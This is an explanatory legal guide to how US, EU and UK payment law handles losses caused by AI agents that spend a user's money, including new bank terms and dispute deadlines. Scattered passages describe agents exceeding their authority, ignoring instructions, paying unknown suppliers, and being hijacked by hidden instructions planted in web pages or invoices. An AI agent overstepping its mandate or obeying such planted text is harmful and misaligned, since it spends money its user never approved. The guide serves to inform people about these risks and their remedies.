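The CFPB's *§ 1005.10 Preauthorized transfers* gives a consumer the right to stop payments that recur at substantially regular intervals if she notifies the bank at least three business days before the scheduled date. To stop a payment due on Friday, December 18, she must call by Tuesday, December 15. The bank may require written confirmation within 14 days of the call, and the oral order lapses if she doesn't send it.

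She can stop one payment or tell the bank that her authorization is no longer valid. If she revokes the authorization, the bank must block all later payments under it, without waiting for the meal-kit company to stop requesting them. The bank may ask for a copy of the revocation she sent the company. If its systems can't block a recurring debit-card charge, it can have a third party block the charge, as long as no money leaves her account.

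She may also be able to argue that the authorization was never valid. An authorization has to be in writing and signed or "similarly authenticated" by the consumer, and under the commentary a merchant can't authorize the payment for her. The commentary doesn't mention a consumer's own AI agent. If the agent's click didn't meet the requirement, the meal-kit company broke the rule, not the bank. Stopping the payments doesn't end the subscription contract.

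This rule doesn't cover irregular purchases, so she can't use it to stop payments by an agent that buys coffee whenever it finds a good price.

### Making the bank investigate

To use Regulation E's error procedure, the consumer must notify the bank within 60 days after it sends the first statement showing the error. The CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors* lets her do this by telephone. If she calls on Friday, November 20, and her bank closes for Thanksgiving but not the day after, the dates are as follows.

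| Date | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| Monday, December 7 (10 business days) | Decide, or provisionally credit the disputed amount and keep investigating |
| Monday, January 4 (45 days) | Finish most longer investigations |
| Thursday, February 18 (90 days) | Finish an investigation of a point-of-sale debit purchase |

The 90-day limit also covers mail and telephone orders, so it presumably covers most of what an agent buys online by debit card. She can spend the provisional credit during the investigation, though the bank may hold back up to $50 if it reasonably believes the transfer was unauthorized. The bank can require written confirmation within 10 business days of her call. If none arrives in time, it doesn't have to give the credit, but it still has to investigate.

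The bank must correct an error within one business day of finding it and report its findings to the customer within three business days of finishing its investigation. If it rejects the claim, it must explain why in writing and, if she asks, give her the documents it relied on. Those might show that the bank assumed she had made the purchase herself.

Banks don't always follow the procedure. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Top Federal Reserve System Violations in 2024* reports that examiners found some banks waiting for a written complaint before they investigated, and others giving provisional credit that the customer couldn't fully use. The same publication's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* warns banks against delaying an investigation by requiring a notarized affidavit or telling the customer to try the merchant first.

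In a 2019 case, the CFPB found that a bank had summarily rejected disputes from customers who had bought from the same merchant before. This practice would be especially unfair to people who use AI agents, because an agent that goes wrong may well keep buying from its user's regular shops.

### Credit cards

The CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, however long she takes to report it. She owes nothing for unauthorized use that occurs after she notifies the issuer. The cardholder also owes nothing if someone without authority orders online using only the details printed on the card.

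As with debit cards, a cardholder who gives someone her card is liable when that person exceeds the authority granted, until she notifies the issuer. But Regulation Z defines unauthorized use more narrowly, requiring that the person using the card lack "actual, implied, or apparent authority", which state law determines. Suppose the household agent finds a card number in the cardholder's email and starts using it to buy groceries. She pays three monthly bills without complaint, then disputes the fourth. Under Regulation E, she could argue that she never gave the agent that card or authorized it to pay. Under Regulation Z, the issuer could answer that her three months of payments made the agent appear authorized.

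Regulation Z is more favorable to the cardholder when an attacker hijacks the agent. Its commentary covers a person who obtained the card, or "otherwise initiated the transaction," through fraud. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page fits those words even without having the card number. The Consumer Bankers Association still considers it unclear how the rule applies to a compromised agent.

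Credit cards also allow a dispute over goods. OpenJurist's *15 USC 1666* counts as a billing error a charge for goods that the cardholder "or his designee" didn't accept, or that didn't arrive as agreed. If the agent orders one lamp and six arrive, the cardholder can dispute the charge. The rule helps less if the agent ignores its instructions and orders six, because the shop that sends six has delivered what was agreed. Marqeta's *Disputes Regulation Z*, a card processor's guide, also excludes disputes about quality.

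She could refuse the six lamps at the door and say that she never accepted them. The shop might reply that the agent was her designee and accepted them by clicking "buy". The shop's argument seems wrong, because a buyer normally has a chance to inspect goods before accepting them, but it is untested. Goodwin expects some users to claim they never accepted goods that they simply regret buying, and notes that the merchant bears the loss in practice when such a dispute succeeds. The shop could still sue her for the price if the contract binds her.

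A cardholder can report unauthorized use by telephone, but not a billing error. For a billing error, the rule published by GovInfo (2018) requires a written notice that reaches the issuer's billing-error address within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. The cardholder doesn't have to contact the shop first. According to PolicyRisk, the issuer has 30 days to acknowledge the notice and two billing cycles, but no more than 90 days, to resolve the dispute.

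For other complaints, such as poor quality, she may be able to raise any claim she has against the shop, except a tort claim, against the issuer. She must first try in good faith to settle with the shop, and the purchase must generally exceed $50 and take place in her home state or within 100 miles of her address. State law determines where an online purchase takes place. The right covers only the unpaid part of the price, so she should raise the claim before she pays the bill.

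The $50 limit also applies to business credit cards, unless the issuer provides 10 or more cards for a firm's employees and the firm agrees to different terms. The rights to dispute goods cover only consumer credit. If the caterer's business card is a credit card, her call on Friday doesn't remove the charges for the two $900 dish orders, because she gave the agent the card and it placed both orders before she called. The card network's terms might still help her.

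### Business accounts and wire transfers

The $2,400 payment to an unknown supplier came from the caterer's business account, so Article 4A applies. Every state has adopted it in substantially the same form, and it also covers consumers' wire transfers. Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *336.4A-202 Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*, a customer is responsible for a payment order that she authorized or that binds her under agency law. According to the official comment, reprinted in the South Carolina Senate's *Journal of the Senate*, an order can bind her through apparent authority and sometimes through estoppel.

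Most business accounts also have an agreed security procedure, such as a password and a one-time code. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the order counts as the customer's "whether or not authorized". The bank therefore usually wins if the agent had a working login. The caterer might argue that a password alone wasn't a commercially reasonable procedure for paying a new supplier. A court would consider her usual payments, what similar banks use and whether she had turned down a safer option.

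A customer can also escape responsibility by proving that the order came neither from someone she had entrusted with payments nor from someone who got the login from a source she controlled. Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-203* applies this "regardless of how the information was obtained or whether the customer was at fault". Even if a hijacked agent isn't someone she entrusted, the attacker worked through access she set up. Her position is better if thieves stole the login from the agent provider's servers, which she arguably doesn't control.

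The first group includes anyone she entrusted with payments "at any time", so an agent stays in that group after she revokes its authority. A consumer can shift later losses to the bank by giving notice, but Article 4A has no equivalent. It does require the bank to follow a customer's written instruction restricting which payment orders it accepts, if the instruction arrives in time to act on and doesn't conflict with the customer's agreement with the bank. The caterer should therefore ask the bank to close the agent's login and also instruct it in writing to refuse all orders from that login.

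The caterer can cancel a payment order if her bank has a reasonable opportunity to act before it accepts the order. The bank normally accepts an order by sending the payment on, so a transfer dated for next Tuesday is usually easy to cancel on Friday, while one that left 10 minutes ago isn't. After acceptance, she generally needs the bank's consent or a payment-system rule that allows cancellation, and later banks in the chain may also have to agree. If the account has a security procedure, the cancellation must go through it unless the bank waives this. She needs her own login or code, because an email from an address the agent can use may not count.

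If an order was neither authorized nor enforceable against her, the bank must refund it. She loses the interest on the refund if she doesn't report the order within a reasonable time, which is at most 90 days after the bank tells her of the payment. If she still hasn't reported it after a year, she generally loses the refund too. Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-204* lets the contract define a reasonable time but not remove the bank's duty to refund.

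Instant payments leave almost no time to cancel. The two American systems are FedNow, which the Federal Reserve runs, and RTP, which belongs to a company owned by large banks. Both deliver money within seconds, at any hour, and the payment is then final. The sender's bank can request a return, but the recipient may refuse. Consumers still have their rights under Regulation E, so a bank may have to reimburse a customer for an unauthorized instant payment from a personal account even if it can't recover the money.

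Stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, offer less protection than bank and card payments. FBT Gibbons describes x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets an agent pay instantly but gives no right to a reversal or chargeback. The firm concludes that Regulation E doesn't protect these payments, though the Consumer Bankers Association considers it unsettled whether the regulation applies to cryptocurrency. A user who wants to be able to dispute an agent's payments shouldn't give it a stablecoin wallet holding much money.

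### Whom to call, what to say and what to keep

The caterer should begin with the account where an hour's delay could cost the most.

1. **The bank that holds the business account.** Ask it to close the agent's login and cancel pending and future-dated transfers through its verified procedure. Send the written instruction to refuse the agent's orders the same morning.
2. **The bank that holds the personal account.** Say that the agent and its provider are no longer authorized, and ask for a new card number and login.
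3. **Each credit card issuer.** Give the same notice by telephone, and send any billing-error dispute in writing to the address on the statement.
4. **Any payment app or wallet the agent used.** Under the CFPB's FAQs, a company that issues an access device and agrees to provide electronic transfers can have the same duties as a bank, so it may have to investigate too.
5. **The banks again, about recurring payments.** Name each company that takes money regularly, and tell that company as well.

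If both accounts are at the same bank, she should ask for separate confirmation for each. For the personal account, she could say:

> I gave an AI agent called [name], run by [company], access to this account. From now on, I do not authorize transfers by that agent, that company or any program acting for them. Please replace the card and login they used. I also want to dispute the payments I am about to list.

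The customer should describe each disputed payment accurately, because different rules apply depending on whether the agent bought the wrong thing, followed a stranger's hidden instructions to pay him, or paid after she called the bank. If she calls every disputed payment fraud, the bank may doubt her valid claims.

She should add these calls to the log she keeps for suppliers, with each bank's reference number, and save a screenshot of the pending payments before they disappear from the list. A letter sent the same day satisfies the 10-business-day and 14-day confirmation rules if it goes to the address the bank gives her. She should keep a copy of the letter with proof of mailing, the statements with the dates the bank sent them, and the instructions she originally gave the agent. Those instructions may not be enough to win a claim against the bank, but she'll need them for any later claim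 against the agent provider.

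## Bank and card-network terms on losses caused by AI agents

Statutes give the caterer most of her rights against her banks, but whoever answers her call will probably start with the bank's contract. In the autumn of 2026, several of the largest American banks rewrote those contracts to account for AI agents, stopped letting agents log in, or did both.

### October: the banks shut agents out

JPMorgan Chase acted first. On October 13, CNBC reported that the bank was blocking outside agents, including Muse and its rival Instinct, from directly accessing customers' accounts (송, 2026, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*). The next day, Bank of America told CNBC that it was limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it worked out who is liable when an AI authorizes a payment. It also wants a person to approve any money that leaves an account (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of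 America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Citi doesn't let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions on its website or app, but customers can still give certain data-sharing companies read-only access.

By October 19, four of the biggest American banks were refusing access to AI agents that used a customer's login, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). On October 27, Bank of America asked customers not to share their passwords with AI assistants.

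A lockout protects a customer only if her bank can recognize the agent. If the caterer's bank had refused her agent's login, the agent couldn't have sent $2,400 to an unknown supplier that way. But according to an October article in Digital Transactions by a company that works with banks, those banks can't reliably distinguish a customer from an agent acting for her. Some agents will therefore get in, and the banks' November terms put the resulting losses on the customer.

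### November: customers answer for the agents that get in

In the week of November 16, Citi added a Section H on outside AI agents to its online user agreement. The agreement's definition of these agents covers software that acts for the customer or on the customer's instructions, even if its action is "non-autonomous" (Citi, 2026). Read literally, the definition might include a budgeting app.

Citi doesn't allow outside agents to log in, and Section H cautions customers against using them at all. If a customer gives an agent her login, or lets it into her account some other way, Citi treats everything it does as authorized. She is responsible for monitoring the agent, and for what it does when it misreads an instruction or exceeds the authority she gave it. If the login leaks, Citi also treats whatever the next person does with it as authorized.

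Section H exempts agents that Citi provides through its website or app, including those built by other companies. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) objects that the same task now carries a different risk depending on whose software does it. An older clause in Section I still applies to the exempt agents. Under that clause, Citi considers any access with the customer's login "duly authorized", no matter who uses it. The exemption therefore doesn't promise customers a refund when a Citi-provided agent makes a mistake.

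PNC changed its terms on November 18, and Citizens emailed its customers a similar warning that week. Inteligencia, summarizing a TechCrunch report of November 18, writes that the banks won't reverse transactions an automated assistant started, even mistaken ones. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) announced new terms, effective November 24, for anyone who keeps using the service after that date. 송 reports that under these terms, a customer authorizes every transaction by a representative, which includes an AI agent, even if the customer didn't want or intend the transaction.

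### What happens after the customer revokes access

A customer who has revoked her agent's access can learn little from the bank and card-network agreements about when the bank will stop treating the agent's acts as hers.

| Bank | The agent's transactions | After revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Citi | Authorized, including any made with a leaked login | Section H sets no date or event that ends the authorization |
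| Wells Fargo | Authorized, even if the customer didn't intend them | Customers should apparently keep written proof that they revoked access |
| Citizens | The customer is responsible, even if a third party exceeds its authority | She must report a signer who should lose access to a joint or business account |

The Wells Fargo advice comes from *Banks warn customers* (Mark, 2026), a short blog post that isn't entirely clear about which bank gave it, though the advice is good at any bank. The Citizens entries come from Citizens Bank's *Citizens Digital Terms and Conditions*. Its general clause on shared logins predates the November email and is subject to separate provisions on unauthorized use. The duty to report a signer applies to an AI agent only by analogy, because an agent isn't a signer.

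Citizens also treats an electronic message as effective only once the bank has received it and had a reasonable chance to act, as far as the law permits. It recommends calling about anything urgent. Citi's customers agree to contact the bank electronically only through its secure message system, so an ordinary email may not count as notice. An agent that still has the login might be able to read those secure messages or send its own, so the customer should change her password first, then call, then confirm by secure message. Citi may record the call, which could help her if she notes the time.

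She should also look for bill payments the agent has scheduled. Citi lets customers stop a payment by telephone if the bank has a reasonable opportunity to act before processing it, but Citi doesn't guarantee that the stop will work.

The authorization probably isn't permanent even though Citi doesn't mention revocation, because Regulation E still protects a personal account once the customer has notified the bank. But neither a customer nor an employee would learn this from Section H alone.

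### The banks' reasons, and the suspicion about deposits

Kelvin Chen, head of policy at the Consumer Bankers Association, says a customer who lends someone her card can't expect the bank to refund her if that person misuses it. In Backbase's *Who's liable when a customer's AI agent authorizes the wrong payment?* (2026), Chen adds that consumer AI tools aren't built to correct mistakes, and that many probably have arbitration clauses that block customers from redress. Customers will then turn to the bank, which didn't choose the agent and can't inspect it.

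The banks had some reason to fear those claims. Lande warned them in January that AI agents could dramatically increase their liability under Regulation E, which suggests that the law does not already make customers bear every such loss.

Banks also worry about fraud because they built their defenses to deal with humans and now face software that uses a customer's credentials, according to panelists in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. A fraud model trained on human habits may block a genuine agent because it fills in forms too quickly, or adapt to agents so much that it lets a thief's through. Bank of America is also concerned that customers may not be able to trace money an agent has moved. If an agent spreads a customer's savings over several accounts overnight, both the customer and the bank may struggle to work out where the money went and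 on whose instructions.

These are good reasons to keep agents away from passwords, but weaker reasons to make customers pay for thefts. A customer can't see an attack on her agent provider's servers, while her bank can at least see a login from a new device and a payment to a new recipient. A bank that doesn't pay for such thefts also has less reason to spend money on catching them.

Critics suspect that the banks are also protecting their deposits, and some of the evidence comes from the banks. Albu reports that American lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into higher-yield products. If an agent moved a household's $20,000 from an account that pays no interest to one that pays 4%, the household would earn $800 a year and the bank would lose a very cheap source of funds. 송 notes that markets wobbled briefly over forecasts that AI would make it easier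 to avoid fees and leave low-rate accounts.

It's hard to tell from the outside whether banks restrict agents for security or to keep deposits, because most of what they have done fits both motives. Read-only access limits fraud, but it also means that customers have to move their savings themselves. A bank can monitor an agent it provides, and that agent is also unlikely to recommend a competitor. Bank of America describes its limits as temporary, until it has protocols for liability. If banks then accept outside agents with capped, revocable credentials, security was probably their main concern. If they accept agents that pay shops but still refuse those that move savings to another bank, keeping deposits probably mattered a good deal.

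### Whether a contract can make a theft "authorized"

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the statute behind Regulation E, prohibits agreements that waive the rights it gives consumers. A bank may offer more protection than the Act does, and a consumer may give up a claim to settle a dispute, but the bank can't put a waiver in its standard terms. Whether Section H is a waiver depends on what the customer would be entitled to without it.

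| What happened | Under Regulation E | Under Section H | Does the clause remove a right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads an instruction and overspends | Customer probably pays until she notifies the bank | Authorized | Probably not |
| A thief uses a login stolen from the agent provider | Unauthorized | Authorized | Yes |
| Hidden instructions hijack the agent | Unsettled | Authorized | Yes, if the law treats the transfer as unauthorized |
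| The agent pays after the customer has told the bank to stop it | Unauthorized | Authorized, if read literally | Yes |

For ordinary overspending, Section H mostly repeats the existing rule. The two conflict most clearly when a login leaks. Suppose a thief steals a customer's login from her agent provider and transfers $3,000 out of her personal account. Regulation E limits her loss to $50 if she reports the theft promptly, but under Section H as written, she loses the whole $3,000.

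Citi's best defense is that a transfer is unauthorized only if whoever made it lacked actual authority, and a customer can give that authority by contract. On this view, she waives nothing by agreeing in advance that whoever holds the login acts for her, because any transfer the holder makes is then authorized. As 송 explains, the payment is already outside the protected category when the dispute begins.

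The CFPB rejected nearly the same argument in its 2021 FAQs, stating that a bank can't rely on a term that removes a consumer's protection because she shared her account information with a third party. The official commentary on Regulation E likewise prohibits agreements that raise a consumer's liability above the regulation's limits. A court might give the FAQs little weight because they are only guidance, but their reasoning is hard to rebut. If a bank could define "authorized" however it liked, it could avoid the limits by calling every theft authorized.

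In Citi's agreement, the sentence on agents that exceed their authority applies "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law", but the sentence on leaked logins, which conflicts most sharply with federal law, has no such exception. If a court struck out the sentence on leaked logins, a severability clause would keep the rest of the agreement in force, so Citi risks little by including it.

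Citi's disputes over refunds for hacked accounts began before AI agents were a factor. New York State sued the bank, accusing it of illegally refusing to reimburse fraud victims. CBS News describes one customer who clicked a link in a text message but didn't enter the information it requested. She reported it to her branch, which told her not to worry. Three days later, a scammer had changed her password, enrolled her in online wire transfers and wired out $40,000. Citi denied her claim. The state argues that Citi wrongly applies the commercial rules for wire transfers to such losses instead of the consumer statute. If Citi is right about wires, the ban on waivers won't help a customer whose AI agent leaks a login that a thief then uses to wire money out.

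### The caterer's business account

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act doesn't protect the caterer's business account, but Article 4A provides some similar protection. With narrow exceptions, a bank and its customer can't change Article 4A's rules on who bears the loss from an unauthorized payment order by contract. Citi's business customers accept responsibility for unauthorized access by employees or third parties who use their login. Citi can't use that clause to deny a refund that Article 4A guarantees, but a bank that followed a reasonable security procedure usually owes no refund.

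Two other clauses in Citi's agreement could matter more to a business like hers, because they help Citi if the business later challenges the security procedure. In one, customers agree that Citi's security procedures are commercially reasonable, though a court decides that question for itself. In the other, they accept that not using the mobile app means declining an additional security procedure.

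Citi also lets customers access personal and business accounts with a single login, at their "sole risk". An agent used to pay household bills could then reach the business account, where the customer has far less protection. It is safer to separate linked accounts before giving an agent access to either.

### Unfair-practices law and California's inquiry

An unenforceable clause can still do harm, because a customer who believes it may never make a claim. Federal law prohibits unfair, deceptive or abusive practices in consumer finance. A bank is arguably deceiving customers about their rights if it tells them that a leaked login makes a theft "authorized" when legally it doesn't. The CFPB took this view of unenforceable contract terms in guidance it issued in 2024 and withdrew in 2025, but the statute didn't change.

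Unfairness is harder to prove. The practice has to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits must not outweigh that injury. The banks can argue that customers can easily avoid the risk by not giving their logins to agents, and that other customers benefit from lower fraud costs. This argument is fairly strong when an agent buys the wrong thing, but much weaker when the customer has revoked access and told the bank, because by then she has done all she can to avoid the loss.

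On December 8, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting these losses to customers. California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices as well as unfair ones, so a term that violates the federal statute might also support a claim under state law, without the state having to prove unfairness, which is harder. Until a court or regulator rules on the terms, a customer whose bank cites one should still file her claim under Regulation E and ask the bank to explain any refusal under the regulation as well as the contract.

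### Visa, Mastercard and American Express

Card agreements contain similar language. Under a Citibank store-card agreement, the cardholder pays for transactions by other people she lets use the account, "even if you did not intend to be responsible for those Transactions". Because the clause refers to "other people", it is unclear whether it covers software, as with "person" in Regulation E. The issuer can't use the clause to charge her more than federal law allows for unauthorized use.

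Visa and Mastercard promise cardholders zero liability for unauthorized charges, instead of the $50 the law permits. The promise doesn't cover authorized transactions, so it gives little protection to a user whose agent overspends.

If a cardholder disputes a charge, the card issuer can try to recover the money from the shop's bank, but only on a ground that the network's rules recognize. Besides technical errors, the main grounds are fraud and complaints about the purchase, such as goods that never arrived, goods that didn't match their description, or a recurring charge after the customer cancelled. A charge caused by an agent's misunderstanding doesn't fit any of these well.

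Fraud is a weak ground for disputing the caterer's two $900 dish orders, because she gave the agent her card and the shop can prove it delivered the dishes to her address. She also can't claim the dishes were misdescribed if the shop sent what the agent ordered. She has a better chance of disputing charges for a subscription the agent took out. If she cancels it with the merchant and the merchant charges her again, she has a recognized ground for a dispute and can prove it with the cancellation message. She wouldn't have that proof if she had told only the agent to cancel.

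An industry commentator quoted in American Banker's *How AI is breaking the financial services learning curve* says that Visa and Mastercard are writing new authentication requirements, spending controls and "liability models" for AI agents. Authentication could help honest cardholders if it shows that a purchase fell outside their instructions, but it could also hurt them, because a valid signed mandate gives the shop good evidence that the customer agreed.

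American Express, by contrast, covers errors by registered agents. A cardholder with this cover doesn't have to present her agent's mistake as fraud or argue about whether a program is a person. The main condition is registration, so the cover excludes an unregistered agent that has copied her card number. It doesn't clearly extend to a hijacked agent, which may carry out an attacker's instructions perfectly, or to a purchase she asked for and later regretted. Before relying on the cover, she should check how American Express treats those cases, how much it will pay and how soon she must claim. Even so, a user who wants an agent to shop unattended is better off giving it a card with this kind of cover than a login to a bank that treats everything the agent does as authorized.

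## Stopping payments in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Under American law, a consumer is liable for payments made by anyone she gave her card to until she notifies the bank. The European Union's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) has no such rule, so her liability depends first on whether she consented to the payment. The directive covers cards, bank transfers and direct debits, and each member state has written it into national law.

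Suppose a customer in Dublin gives a shopping agent her debit card number and the login to her personal account.

### How long she can withdraw consent

Under Article 64, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form she agreed with her bank. She can withdraw consent until the payment becomes irrevocable. If she withdraws consent to a series of payments, such as a subscription, all future payments in the series count as unauthorized.

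Article 80 sets the deadline, which depends on the type of payment.

| Payment | Last chance to revoke it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary bank transfer | Before the bank receives the order |
| Bank transfer dated for a later day | End of the business day before that date |
| Direct debit | End of the business day before the agreed date |
| Card payment through a shop | Before she consents to the shop's charge |

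After the deadline, she needs her bank's agreement to revoke a payment, and for direct debits and card payments she also needs the payee's. An agent can choose a product and pay for it within seconds, so she will rarely be able to revoke a single purchase. But if the agent scheduled a transfer for Tuesday, she can cancel it until the end of Monday.

She can also get some authorized payments back. If the agent signed her up for an €80 meal kit paid by direct debit in euros, she can reclaim each payment within eight weeks without giving a reason, though she may still owe the company under the contract. The right is narrower for card payments. If the agent lets a hotel charge her card without fixing the amount, and the hotel takes €900 for a stay she could reasonably have expected to cost €300, she can claim the whole €900 from her bank. The bank then has 10 business days to pay or explain its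 refusal.

### Who pays before and after she notifies the bank

A customer must tell her bank without undue delay when she learns that someone has stolen, misappropriated or misused her card or login. Under Article 70, the bank must give her a free way to do this at any time, though it may charge for a replacement card. Once she has notified the bank, it must prevent all further use of the card or login. For 18 months after that, it must also give her the means to prove that she notified it, if she asks.

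Article 73 requires the bank to refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day, unless the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them in writing to the national authority. The customer loses the right to a refund if she unduly delays reporting the payment, and in any case if she hasn't reported it within 13 months.

Article 74 lets the bank pass some or all of the loss back to her. She may have to bear up to €50 if the loss came from a lost, stolen or misappropriated card or login, but nothing if she couldn't have detected the problem before the payment. She bears the whole loss if she acted fraudulently, or if she deliberately or through gross negligence broke her duty to protect her credentials. After she notifies the bank, she bears no loss from further misuse unless she acted fraudulently, even if she had been careless before.

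A business can agree with its bank to give up several of these protections, including the right to withdraw consent and the rule on losses after notification, but it cannot waive the bank's basic duty to refund. Some countries treat very small firms as consumers. If the caterer ran her business in the EU, she would need to check both her contract and her country's law.

### When the customer gave the agent access

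If the Dublin customer asks for a €40 coffee maker and the agent buys one for €400, she can argue that she never consented to that payment. The bank can answer that she had agreed that entering her card details counts as consent, and had let the agent enter them. The law firm Ashurst considers it unclear who is liable when an agent exceeds its mandate or misreads its instructions. The law firm Osborne Clarke expects disputes to depend on whether the user authorized the particular payee, amount and timing, and whether there is evidence of it. A signed mandate with a €50 limit would help the customer, while a vague instruction in a chat would probably help the bank.

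Even if the payment was unauthorized, the bank may argue that the customer caused the loss by sharing her login. PSD2's preamble gives keeping security codes beside a payment card, where others can easily read them, as an example of gross negligence. Giving a password to a reputable agent provider seems less careless, but it is deliberate, and Article 74 also covers deliberate breaches. If the bank's terms prohibit sharing, the bank may not need to prove carelessness. The customer could reply that those terms must be "objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate", and that a ban on every agent, however secure, does not meet that standard.

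The rule on losses after notification covers a "lost, stolen or misappropriated" card or login, but the customer gave hers to the agent willingly. If the agent keeps using them after she withdraws permission, it has arguably misappropriated them, but she is safer not relying on that argument alone. She should tell the bank that she withdraws consent to all payments by the agent and that the agent may misuse her card and login. If she says only that she has "stopped using" the agent, she may not have given the notice that Article 74 requires.

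A European bank would struggle to enforce a clause like Citi's, which treats whatever anyone does with a leaked login as authorized. Article 107 of PSD2 prohibits banks from departing from the directive's rules to a customer's detriment, except where the directive allows it. The bank's best argument is that PSD2 lets the bank and the customer agree on the form of consent. But under Article 72, a record that someone used her card or login doesn't necessarily prove that she authorized the payment. That rule would have little effect if a contract could treat every use as consent.

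The customer could also have the agent pay through a licensed payment initiation service, a company that starts bank transfers on a customer's behalf. The service must identify itself to the bank each time and can't change the amount or payee. The bank can block it only for documented reasons connected with unauthorized or fraudulent access, so the blanket lockouts that American banks imposed in October would be hard to justify against licensed services. If a payment proves unauthorized, the bank refunds the customer first, then recovers the money from the service if the service is liable. However, she can't revoke a payment after consenting to the service starting it.

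### Whether an agent can pass strong customer authentication

Strong customer authentication checks that the person paying is the account holder and agrees to the payment. As Pinsent Masons explain, it requires at least two independent elements out of something the payer knows, has or is. A password and a code from the payer's phone would do, as would the phone and a fingerprint. For online payments, the approval must also be tied to the amount and the payee, so a code for €40 at one shop shouldn't work for €400 at another. According to Freshfields (2026), payment providers in the UK and the EU must apply the check when a user initiates an electronic payment, but there are exemptions, including for many small purchases.

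An agent can sometimes pass the bank's check by entering the customer's password and, if it can read her text messages, the code as well. The bank then records a successful check, although the customer may have been asleep. That record shows only that the bank couldn't distinguish her from her software. Osborne Clarke find no special regime for agents in EU law, and nothing in the ordinary rules clearly lets a program take the account holder's place.

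The safer designs require her to authenticate. She can approve each basket with a fingerprint, as users of OpenAI's Dots do in its wallet, but then the agent can't buy anything while she sleeps. Or she can authenticate once, when she gives a shop permission to take later payments itself. Ashurst says that authentication is also needed when an agent sets up this permission. Giving a shop permission in advance suits a weekly grocery order better than purchases by an agent that compares prices at 10 shops.

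A customer whose bank doesn't require the check bears none of the loss from an unauthorized payment, even if she was grossly negligent, unless she acted fraudulently. A shop or shop's bank that fails to accept the check must compensate the customer's bank for the loss.

This is a liability shift, a rule that moves a loss to the party that failed to take a stated precaution. The shop pays because it could have accepted a security check that would probably have stopped the thief, even if it didn't know about him and did nothing dishonest. The rule doesn't cover revocation. If an agent passes the check with the customer's password and phone code, the shop has taken the precaution, even if the customer revoked the agent's authority an hour earlier.

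### A €400 payment on each side of the notice

At 9:05 a.m. on Friday, the agent starts a €400 card payment. At 9:15, the Dublin customer withdraws her consent and reports the agent to her bank. The agent starts another card payment at 9:25. The table shows what she would pay if she did nothing fraudulent.

| Facts about the 9:05 payment | Her share of the 9:05 payment | Her share of the 9:25 payment |
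|---|---|---|
| The agent's click counts as her consent | €400 | €0 |
| Unauthorized, and she wasn't grossly negligent | €50 at most | €0 |
| Unauthorized, but she broke her duties deliberately or through gross negligence | €400 | €0 |
| Unauthorized, and her bank didn't require strong customer authentication | €0 | €0 |

The second column applies if the bank accepts her report as notice of misappropriation. The bank must then refund the 9:25 payment by the end of Monday. If the shop failed to accept strong customer authentication, the bank can recover the €400 from the shop or its bank. Otherwise her bank will probably bear the loss, which is fair because it had a duty to block the card.

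As in the United States, a later collection date probably wouldn't help her. If the agent placed the order at 9:05 and the shop collected the money on Wednesday, her share would still be the one shown for the 9:05 payment.

### What the new EU regulation would change

A new Payment Services Regulation will replace these rules, but it isn't law yet. The European Parliament's economic committee approved the agreed text by 50 votes to 2 in May (Agence Europe, *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states, adopted it by 27 votes to 0 on October 29 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). In early November, the full Parliament still had to vote. The regulation would enter into force 20 days after publication, and most of its rules would apply 21 months after that, according to PwC Legal.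 If the EU published it in January 2027, those rules would apply from autumn 2028.

The agreed text in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) keeps the €50 share, the deadlines for revoking a payment and the rule on losses after notification. It also adds a provision that would help customers whose agents are hijacked. Under this provision, a payment is not authorized if a third party "initiated or modified" it without the user's consent. That seems to cover an attacker who uses hidden text to change the payee on an invoice, even if the agent then pays with genuine credentials. It applies much less clearly when an agent merely picks the wrong coffee maker.

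The new text would also require the bank to prove that a disputed payment was authorized, whereas PSD2 requires proof that it was authenticated. Showing that the payment passed strong customer authentication wouldn't necessarily be enough, which matters if the agent passed the check by itself. Before rejecting a claim, the bank would have to ask the customer what happened.

But some refunds would take longer. Under PSD2, a bank can miss the next-day deadline only if it suspects fraud. The new text would also allow a delay if the bank suspects that the customer was grossly negligent or deliberately breached her duties, and would give the bank 15 business days to investigate. A customer who admits she gave an agent her password could wait three weeks.

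The regulation would require banks to let customers set spending limits, per payment or over a period. If someone raised a limit remotely, the increase would take effect only after four hours, so a hijacked agent couldn't raise the limit and immediately empty the account. Customers could turn off the delay, but that change would also take four hours. If the bank had objective reasons to suspect that a payment was fraudulent, it would have to suspend the payment or bear the loss. An unusual payment isn't enough by itself to justify suspicion, so the bank might not have to stop an agent just because it started buying kitchen equipment at night.

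The agreed text would extend liability to more companies. A shop's bank that used an exemption from strong customer authentication would have to cover the resulting loss to the customer's bank. Card networks and technology suppliers that failed to provide the services needed for that authentication would be liable in proportion to their failure, up to the amount of the payment. The text doesn't similarly extend liability to a shop that ignores a customer's message revoking her agent's authority.

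### The United Kingdom

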